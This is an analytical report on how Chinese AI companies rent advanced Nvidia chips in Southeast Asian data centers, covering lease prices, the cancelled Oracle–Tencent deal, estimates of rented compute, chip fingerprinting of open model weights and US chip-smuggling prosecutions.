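The largest of these leases was also the cheapest per chip. Tencent agreed earlier in 2026 to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in several of Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers for five years. The Financial Times reported the deal on 30 September and put its value at about $7 billion, with about 30 percent due upfront, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Five years have 43,800 hours, so the price was:

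$7,000,000,000 ÷ (100,000 × 43,800) = $1.60 per chip-hour

Paying early raises the effective cost of a lease above this figure. If Tencent paid $2.1 billion at the start and the rest in equal monthly installments, and could otherwise have earned 10 percent a year on the money, the deal would have cost it as much as a lease at $1.73 with no upfront payment. That rate is still far below what Datasection charged.

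| Contract | Chip | Term | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection, Osaka | B200 | 3 years | $3.09 |
| Datasection, Sydney | B300 | 3 years | $3.67, including the setup fee |
| Oracle and Tencent | Not named | 5 years | About $1.60 |
| Market rate, October 2025 | H100 | 1 year | About $1.70 |
| Market rate, August 2026 | H100 | 1 year | About $2.80 |

The market rates come from a SemiAnalysis index, which Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* used to judge the price. Nobody has said which chips Tencent was renting, so the price is hard to compare with Datasection's. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per B200, Datasection's $3.09 comes to about $1.35 per H100-equivalent. If Oracle's chips were H100s, Tencent was paying more than Datasection's customer for the same computing power. If they were B200s, Tencent was paying about 70 cents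 per H100-equivalent, roughly half what Datasection's customer paid.

B200s seem unlikely at that price. Tom's Hardware calculated that 100,000 B200s would cost $5.44 billion at the price Datasection paid for its servers. Oracle would have $1.56 billion left over five years for everything else, or 36 cents per chip-hour. DayOne's revenue gives an idea of what the building and electricity alone might cost. It took in $512 million in the first half of 2026 and was billing for 666 megawatts by the end of June, which works out to at least 18 cents an hour for each kilowatt. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so housing and powering it would cost 25 cents an hour or more. A B200 draws more power and would cost more to house. That would leave Oracle very little for networking, staff, interest and profit, even if it bought its servers for less than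 Datasection did.

Tom's Hardware assumed that the deal involved older chips or chips from another maker, and thought the price fitted the H100 or H200. The Financial Times said that both American and Chinese restrictions kept the chips out of China, which points to the H200. By then the United States had cleared Tencent to buy H200s, but China had let in only about 10,000 for the company. Blackwell chips, by contrast, were unavailable mainly because of the American rules.

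The date of the agreement also matters, because the market rate for an H100 rose by about 65 percent between October 2025 and August 2026. A price of $1.60 an hour for an H100 or H200 would have been unremarkable for a customer that signed early in 2026, took 100,000 chips and committed for five years, but a bargain for one that signed the same deal in September.

### Why customers paid earlier and signed for longer

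The Financial Times reported that leases of this kind were getting longer and required larger upfront payments. Datasection's extra order began in September 2025 with a six-month term, but in January 2026 the parties raised the fee and extended the contract to September 2027.

One reason was that operators have to buy the chips before they can collect any rent. Datasection ordered servers worth $793 million for Osaka and Sydney. Its largest shareholder lent it up to $35 million at 4 percent interest, without collateral, according to Datasection's *極度方式基本契約の締結及び資金の借入に関するお知らせ* (2025), another Japanese notice. In September 2025 it also issued warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. If holders used all of them, the company would receive up to 55.8 billion yen, or about $380 million, according to Datasection's *発行登録追補書類* (2025), a filing with Japanese regulators. Together,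 the loan and the warrants would cover at most about half the cost of the servers. The customer paid another $74 million through the Sydney setup fee.

Large operators asked for money in advance too. Between June and August 2026, Oracle received $11.4 billion in customer prepayments that included a significant financing component, an accounting term meaning that the customer pays so early that it is in effect lending to the supplier. Oracle did not name the customers, and its requests for such payments had extended well beyond its Chinese business. In the previous quarter it had signed $67 billion of AI contracts, mostly with customers who either prepaid for chips or brought their own. It needed the cash because it was spending more than its business brought in. Tencent's 30 percent would have come to $2.1 billion, almost two-fifths of the cost of 100,000 B200s and a larger share of the cost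 of older chips.

Suppliers could ask for these terms because chips were scarce. Oracle said 97.9 percent of its AI chips were in use and that customers renewing their contracts paid 20 percent more on average, even though most of those chips were at least four years old. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in August that the company could resell its existing orders for over 30 percent more than it had paid a few months earlier. Customers who expected prices to keep rising could use a long contract to lock in a price as well as a supply of chips.

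Tencent's prepayments for computing came to 86 billion yuan, or almost $13 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. That total is calculated from its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investments. Free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan that quarter, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), and would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan without the prepayments. The prepayments covered computing of every kind, including inside China, and Tencent did not say how much went to foreign operators.

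The risk of new American rules probably also raised the share that Chinese customers paid upfront. An operator that has bought thousands of chips for one customer could suddenly lose that customer if the rules change. A larger upfront payment shifts more of that risk from the operator and its lenders to the customer.

### How the Oracle deal ended

Tencent and Oracle's lease lasted less than a year. On 4 November 2026, five weeks after revealing the deal, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled it. US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, according to a Reuters summary of the report in The Business Times, *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent*. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips.

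The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, attributed the cancellation to the American pressure. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to its requests for comment. It is not publicly known whether Tencent had already paid the $2.1 billion or whether Oracle returned it.

No published rule clearly required Oracle to cancel, and BIS did not issue its rule on remote access until 16 November. But Oracle is an American company with many other interests in Washington, so officials could influence it without a new regulation. They would have found an operator in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur harder to influence, although Nvidia could also pressure those companies. The Insider reports that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to customers outside China. An operator that built a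 data center for a single Chinese customer could meet that condition only if it had enough other business.

The cancellation may have cost Oracle very little. Rents had risen since the two companies signed, and almost all of Oracle's chips were in use, so it could probably rent the chips from the cancelled lease to someone else for more. Tencent would have to pay the new price for a replacement. If the chips were H100s, renting 100,000 of them at the August rate would cost an extra $1.20 per chip-hour, or about $5.3 billion over five years. Tencent might not find that many chips, but if it did, it could reduce the extra cost by negotiating a discount for a long lease.

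### Who loses if the rules change

Datasection can end its contracts if US rules on China change, according to ServerNews. The company said demand was strong enough that it could easily find other customers, and it expected to stop operations for "say, a week" at worst. That was optimistic for a cluster whose network and security system were designed for one customer, but market conditions in 2026 favored operators. The right to end a contract would be worth much less if rents fell below what an operator needed to repay its loans.

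Aolani would be in a weaker position. At Datasection's Osaka price, 36,000 B200s would earn about $970 million a year, so repaying $2.5 billion would take more than two and a half years, even before operating costs. If ByteDance had to leave in the first year, Aolani would need new customers for a cluster worth 25 times its existing hardware. That could ruin Aolani or cost ByteDance its money, depending on who paid for the chips.

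Under the November 2026 rule, operators already providing more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Chinese customer does not have to apply, but it loses access if the operator cannot get a license. Operators may also face questions about past rentals, since BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered those rentals.

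DayOne owns none of its tenants' chips, and its take-or-pay contracts should protect it for years if a tenant's servers sit idle, provided the tenant is able and willing to pay. DayOne warned investors that it depended on a small number of customers, and disclosed that the Pentagon had designated two of them as Chinese military companies. In November it paused its share sale, according to *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Bloomberg's sources blamed investors' doubts about the high prices of data center companies in general. Two other operators had dropped or delayed listings before BIS issued the rule.

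## How much do Chinese AI developers depend on chips rented abroad?

ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026, Chinese companies were renting large clusters abroad with the combined computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s. That is about as much as the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Rented chips supplied about a fifth of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, and about a third of what they could use to train their most advanced models. Most of the estimate depends on inferences about who uses a few very large data centers, and the evidence about individual models is patchy.

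### Who trains abroad

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, citing two people with direct knowledge. The same people said training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rule. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*.

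Losing the H20 could push training abroad even though the chip was poorly suited to training. It had about 15 percent of the H200's computing speed, but its high memory bandwidth made it good for inference, the work of answering users' questions. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 attempt to count the country's chips. Without new H20s, the companies probably had to use more of their faster chips in China for inference, which left fewer for training.

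Chinese companies were increasingly using Chinese chips for inference within China. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, studied 1,604 job postings from Chinese AI companies. Its best guess was that the companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Alibaba and ByteDance use rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China as well as to train models.

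China's data rules keep some training inside the country. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the big technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of China, so customizing a model on a Chinese client's own records has to be done there. The rules affect pre-training much less, because most of the text it uses is public. Customizing a model also takes far fewer chips than pre-training, so the rules still allow the largest training jobs to run abroad.

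The Financial Times named DeepSeek as an exception. It trained in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the American bans, and Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to help it use Chinese chips. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* later reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwell chips smuggled into China. In February 2026 a senior US official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If these reports are right, DeepSeek still trained in China but needed more chips than it had collected before the bans.

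Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other developers on data centers abroad. According to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Triolo said the others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Moonshot is much smaller than Alibaba, and its use of foreign chips became a diplomatic issue in the summer of 2026.

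### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, the same day Fortune (2026) reported the launch. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot did not publish the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run or examine the model, until the last week of July, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Some reports treat the launch and the publication of the weights as one event.

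The White House made its accusation on 22 July, between those two dates. Nobody outside Moonshot could have examined the published weights by then, so the accusation must have had some other basis. According to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, the accusation came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, who cited American intelligence.

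Kratsios said in a post on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The GB300 combines Blackwell chips with a central processor. If Moonshot bought the servers, the seller needed a license under the headquarters test, wherever the servers were. If it only rented time on chips in Thailand, the narrow reading of the 2023 rule required no license. Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were or who owned the ones in Thailand.

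He also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, in this case Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the official had presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs.

On 31 July Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors, to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The chips supplied a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Alibaba called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless", Rooprai reported for Reuters. According to The Next Web, Alibaba did not deny the 20,000-chip agreement and declined to say which chips were involved.

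The cluster's computing power depends heavily on which Hopper chips it contains. Hopper also includes the H800 and the H20, which Alibaba could once lawfully buy for use in China. A cluster of 20,000 H200s would supply about 20,000 H100-equivalents, but the same number of H20s would supply only about 3,000. The cluster's location is also unclear. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and re-rented them to customers in China. Moonshot's agreement with Alibaba could therefore cover chips abroad that Alibaba rents from a foreign owner, or chips in China.

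The Next Web's article says that Moonshot trained K3 on these 20,000 chips. The Reuters summary of the same Bloomberg report does not say this, and "computing power behind the Kimi models" could include answering users' questions. Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but its source did not specify whether the company rented or bought them.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation, but it is not known to have commented on the chips. Reuters could not reach the company about Bloomberg's report.

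### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence about K3 and five other Chinese models. He had found a way to identify the type of chip developers used at the start of training.

Before training begins, software, usually PyTorch, fills a model with random-looking numbers. PyTorch generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. It splits this work among many parallel workers on the chip, and how many workers it uses depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 systems have 152, according to Tom's Hardware.

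The number of workers determines where each number ends up in the model. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers both the seed and the arrangement can therefore work out the chip's layout.

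Training changes almost all of a model's starting numbers, but a few survive. For example, a model has weights for some symbols that never appeared in its training text, and training can leave those weights untouched. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then tested the matches on weights he had held back from the search. By his statistical model, the best accidental match in a search of that size would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. His strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

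| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

DePue also ran the software on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly changed the remaining 8, according to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and the B300 failed. That fits DeepSeek's account of training V3 on H800s, which have the same layout as the H100. The method also gave the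 right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

The only alternative DePue identified was AMD's MI300X chip, which the United States also restricts. It has 304 processing units, and a user can switch off enough of them to produce the Blackwell layouts. He could rule out the MI300X for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values for which the two companies' chips produce different results, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. He could not rule it out for the other five models, but a developer would have had to switch off half of every AMD chip for no obvious reason.

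The evidence that these developers had access to Blackwell chips is strong, but outsiders had checked only part of it by mid-November. DePue said that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results. The public code covered only some of the models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

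The evidence about training is weaker because a developer could create a model's starting numbers on one chip and train it on others, or build a new model from an old one. K3.1-Pro, for instance, is a further-trained version of K3, so the six models came from at most five large training runs. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the report acknowledged that its findings support "without proving" the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell chips.

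The weights contain no information about where a chip was or who owned it, so a smuggled B300 in Inner Mongolia and a rented one in Johor would leave the same trace. The result for K3 is consistent with Kratsios's claim about GB300s in Thailand, and the results for DeepSeek fit the reports of smuggling equally well.

The method also works only on models with published weights, which excludes ByteDance's main Doubao models. The newest models that DePue tested from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had Hopper traces. This is consistent with the reports that Alibaba trains abroad, because operators in Southeast Asia also rent out Hopper chips. The evidence therefore has little bearing on ByteDance and Alibaba, the two companies that the Financial Times named in 2025.

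Assuming that all the training was done on Blackwell chips, DePue estimated that K3 would have taken about 4,500 of them, V4-Pro about 3,000 and the five runs together about 12,000. These figures are rough. For V4-Flash, he considered 1,000 to 1,500 chips for six to eight weeks likely, but anything from 250 to 4,500 chips possible.

Even so, 12,000 Blackwell chips supply only about 28,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies were renting. The final training runs for several leading models would fit in a very small part of that rented capacity. Experiments, abandoned runs, inference and other developers' models also take computing power. Limits on renting would therefore reduce the number of experiments a company could run and users it could serve long before they made a single large training run impossible.

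### How analysts estimate the total

Operators do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served these customers, and none would say. Analysts therefore have to work from press reports, imports, power capacity and guesses about who uses each building.

ChinaTalk's estimate of April 2026 tried to add up everything:

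| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

To estimate remote access, ChinaTalk gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes and sampled from those ranges many times. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor contributed the most uncertainty. ChinaTalk then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was a little over 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

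A companion article by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million. He estimated that training Chinese models and serving their users needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that companies were using 20 percent of their total capacity:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2,790,000

The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the total depends heavily on the 20 percent figure. At 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million. The demand estimate also doesn't measure how many of the chips are abroad.

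A month later, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated a minimum of 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on reported rentals, and a maximum of about 9 million. For the maximum, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies had sold worldwide since 2022, then subtracted chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business and chips that American AI developers were using. American, European and other customers also rent the remaining chips, so the maximum is a limit rather than a plausible estimate, and King thought the true figure was probably close to the minimum.

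The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents currently available to China are rented. It forecast that 2.8 million of 8.8 million would be rented by the end of 2027, according to a Russian summary by ServerNews. The rented share would rise from 22 to 32 percent, and renting would account for more than two-fifths of the total growth. The institute was urging Washington to restrict foreign rentals at the time, so the forecast seems to describe what would happen without new limits.

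For its November estimate, ChinaTalk used a new model and also looked at Epoch AI's data on individual data centers. In Johor and Batam, sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. About 94 percent of the foreign capacity that Epoch tracks at such sites was in three Johor data centers: DayOne's sites at Nusajaya and Kempas, and one belonging to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the investment firm Bain Capital. Most of the rest was at an Oracle site in Batam.

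Before the November 2026 rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that foreign leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies a little under 2 gigawatts when it made the forecast. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, 2 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s. This is roughly in line with ChinaTalk's estimate if some of the space holds other equipment. SemiAnalysis predicted slower growth in power than the Institute for Progress predicted in computing capacity, but both could be right because newer chips do more work per watt.

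### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of computing power rented abroad range from a fifth to more than a third, even though most analysts put the rented amount at around 1 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | Compared with | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million, all sources | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million, all sources | 22% |
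| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million, all sources | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | At least 1.2 million | About 6 million, all sources | About 20% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, large clusters only | 1.2 million | About 3.6 million in large clusters | About 33% |

ChinaTalk gave only the rented amount and the shares for November, so the two totals in the table are the rented amount divided by the shares. The rented share fell so much because ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese computing power more than doubled between April and November, while its estimate of the rented part grew by less than a fifth. Some of the change reflects new chips and some reflects the new model, but ChinaTalk did not separate the two.

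The share is higher in November because ChinaTalk counted computing power as usable for frontier training only if it was in a cluster of more than 2,000 chips. Chinese-made chips tend to be in smaller clusters than rented ones, so this rule excludes more of the domestic supply than of the rented supply. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. That doubt was probably mistaken, since distance hardly matters for training, and the Financial Times had already reported that Chinese companies were training abroad.

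Some analysts leave rented chips out of China's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Its total seems to cover only chips that Chinese companies owned, so this third cannot be added to ChinaTalk's rented third. King likewise wrote that rentals could be raising China's computing power by more than 60 percent. A 60 percent increase would make rentals 37.5 percent of the new total, close to ChinaTalk's figure for April.

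The April figure for rentals may have been too high. If Chinese companies were renting 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November, and sites in Johor and Batam had added 700,000 since January, they started the year with about 500,000. Steady growth would have brought them to around 750,000 by mid-April, within ChinaTalk's range but well below its median. Import figures also suggest a lower number. Fernholz cites an Epoch estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them were B200s, they would supply only about 630,000 H100-equivalents, and some went to other customers. But the import figure may be unreliable, because Fernholz's article also attributes to Epoch a smuggling estimate far higher than the one Epoch published.

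The greatest uncertainty is who the tenants are and what they run. The leases with published chip counts, including Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance and Tencent's cancelled one with Oracle, come to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of ChinaTalk's 1.2 million. The rest depends mainly on the assumption that Chinese companies fill the big Johor sites with AI chips. DayOne's revenue makes it very likely that ByteDance is a tenant there, but ByteDance reportedly wanted much of its space for video and online shopping. If ordinary servers occupy a large part of these buildings, the total rented AI computing power could be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents lower. It could also be higher, because Epoch's site data would not include a Chinese developer that rents a few thousand chips through a broker in Europe or the United States.

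## How does renting abroad differ from smuggling chips into China?

Smuggling and renting often begin the same way. A company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand orders servers from an American manufacturer and says it will use them itself. A company that rents them out keeps the servers in its data center and lets a Chinese customer log in, while one in a smuggling scheme sends them on to China, contrary to what it told the manufacturer. US prosecutors have built most of their cases on such false statements. None of the six American smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026 involves chips that stayed abroad for a Chinese customer to rent.

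### The American cases

In late 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments said jointly that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Six cases that the Justice Department announced between August 2025 and October 2026 also total 17 defendants, if one company is counted.

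| Case and date announced | Defendants | What prosecutors allege | Period | Arrests, pleas and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | 2 | Exports worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | 2023 to 2024 | Probably one sentence of a year and a day |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 4 | 400 A100s sent to China, two more shipments attempted | September 2023 to November 2025 | Four arrests |
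| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | 4 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas from one man and his company, two arrests |
| Super Micro servers, New York, March 2026 | 3 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them sent to China | 2024 to 2025 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
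| Thai orders, Georgia, March 2026 | 3 | A $170 million order that the seller never filled | May 2023 to 2024 | One arrest, two surrenders |
| Earthmade Computer, California, October 2026 | 1 | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | 2023 to 2024 | One arrest |

Apart from the guilty pleas and the sentencing, these are allegations. A judge excluded key evidence in one case, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

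The smaller cases involved too few chips to train a large model. Freifeld reported for Reuters that ALX Solutions bought just over 200 H100s in a year and declared that the users were in Singapore and Japan. The Florida group bought its chips through a company that called itself a realtor but never took part in a real estate deal, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The group allegedly got 400 A100s to China, which supply about as much computing power as 126 H100s. Agents stopped its last two shipments, which consisted of 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.

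Operation Gatekeeper was far larger. The owner of a Houston company, Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million, according to his plea agreement, which The Wire China quotes. Lenovo said the buyer had lied about his identity and his compliance with the rules, and that it had thought the sale was an ordinary domestic one. Domestic sales need no export license, so Lenovo had less reason to ask where the chips would end up. More than $50 million of the money came by bank transfer from China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers listed the chips as generic computer parts.

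The Earthmade case involved an unusual alleged buyer, the Chinese government. An FBI official said the company's owner had sold it American technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with papers naming buyers who needed no license, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

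#### The dummy servers

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. Prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their user. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. In about three weeks in the spring of 2025, servers worth at least $510 million took this route.

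Super Micro's inspectors wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. The inspectors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. If each real server held eight chips, almost 17,000 chips were missing. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded the broker and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and move them onto the replicas. The broker later answered the Commerce inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

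The contractor pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The co-founder denies the charges. The servers reportedly went to Alibaba through a company in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but Alibaba denies receiving them. If the report is right, Alibaba was getting smuggled chips while also renting chips abroad.

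#### An order that failed

In the Georgia case, the seller's checks worked. In October 2023 one of the defendants ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, in the name of a Thai company. The defendant signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million toward the price. The seller noticed that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails, but someone who had a company in China was. The chip manufacturer then could not confirm who would use the chips in Thailand. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company, also failed.

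The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* quotes the defendants' text messages. When one man drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, another told him, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and explained that doing so would attract the US government's attention.

#### Sentences, and cases in Asia

Violating the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, carries up to 20 years in prison. In the only sentence reported so far, a federal court in California imposed a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The district and the charge fit the ALX case.

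Asian governments have prosecuted smugglers too. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the servers, in deals worth about $390 million, Lim reported. Because the alleged offense was deceiving the suppliers, Singapore could bring the case without enforcing American export rules. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips. Of these, 74 servers allegedly reached China, with about 590 chips at eight per server.

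### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few public records, so analysts have to infer the total from trade data, resellers' advertisements and deals journalists uncover.

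Two newer estimates cover all years together. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count included 452,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, while Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 had been smuggled by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figure is almost a third lower although it came out months later, so the gap of more than 200,000 H100-equivalents comes from differences in the analysts' methods.

Smuggling seems to have continued at a high rate in 2025. According to PC Gamer, smugglers sent $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls that year. At the prices legitimate buyers paid, $1 billion buys roughly 43,000 H100-equivalents. Hao Global agreed to pay Lenovo about $23,000 per H100 or H200, and Datasection's B200s in Osaka cost about $54,000 each, or just under $24,000 per H100-equivalent. Smugglers charge more, so the smuggled total was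 probably lower.

The $1 billion estimate may be too low. According to the New York indictment, $510 million of servers were headed to China during just three weeks of the same three-month period. Either that one scheme accounted for about half of all the smuggling in the period, or the estimate missed some of it.

The six American prosecutions leave most of Epoch's estimated smuggling unexplained. Prosecutors describe roughly $1 billion of chips and servers that reached China or nearly did, counting only $510 million from the New York case. By the same conversion, that would be about 42,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of Epoch's total. If all of the New York case's $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, the share rises to about 20 percent.

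### Contracts, ownership and evidence

| | Smuggling | Renting abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip ends up | Usually in a data center in China | In a data center outside China |
| Who owns it | The Chinese buyer | The operator, its investors or another non-Chinese company |
| What paper exists | False statements about the user, mislabeled shipping documents | A service contract, invoices and sometimes announcements to shareholders |
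| How the customer pays | The full price of the hardware, often through intermediaries | Fees over the term, sometimes with a large sum upfront |
| Size | From a few hundred chips to $2.5 billion of servers | About 300 servers in early deals, 5,000 to 100,000 chips in later ones |
| Term | Until the chip fails or the owner sells it | From a few weeks to five years, sometimes longer |
| Whether anyone can cut off access | Rarely, once the chip is in China | Yes, the operator can |
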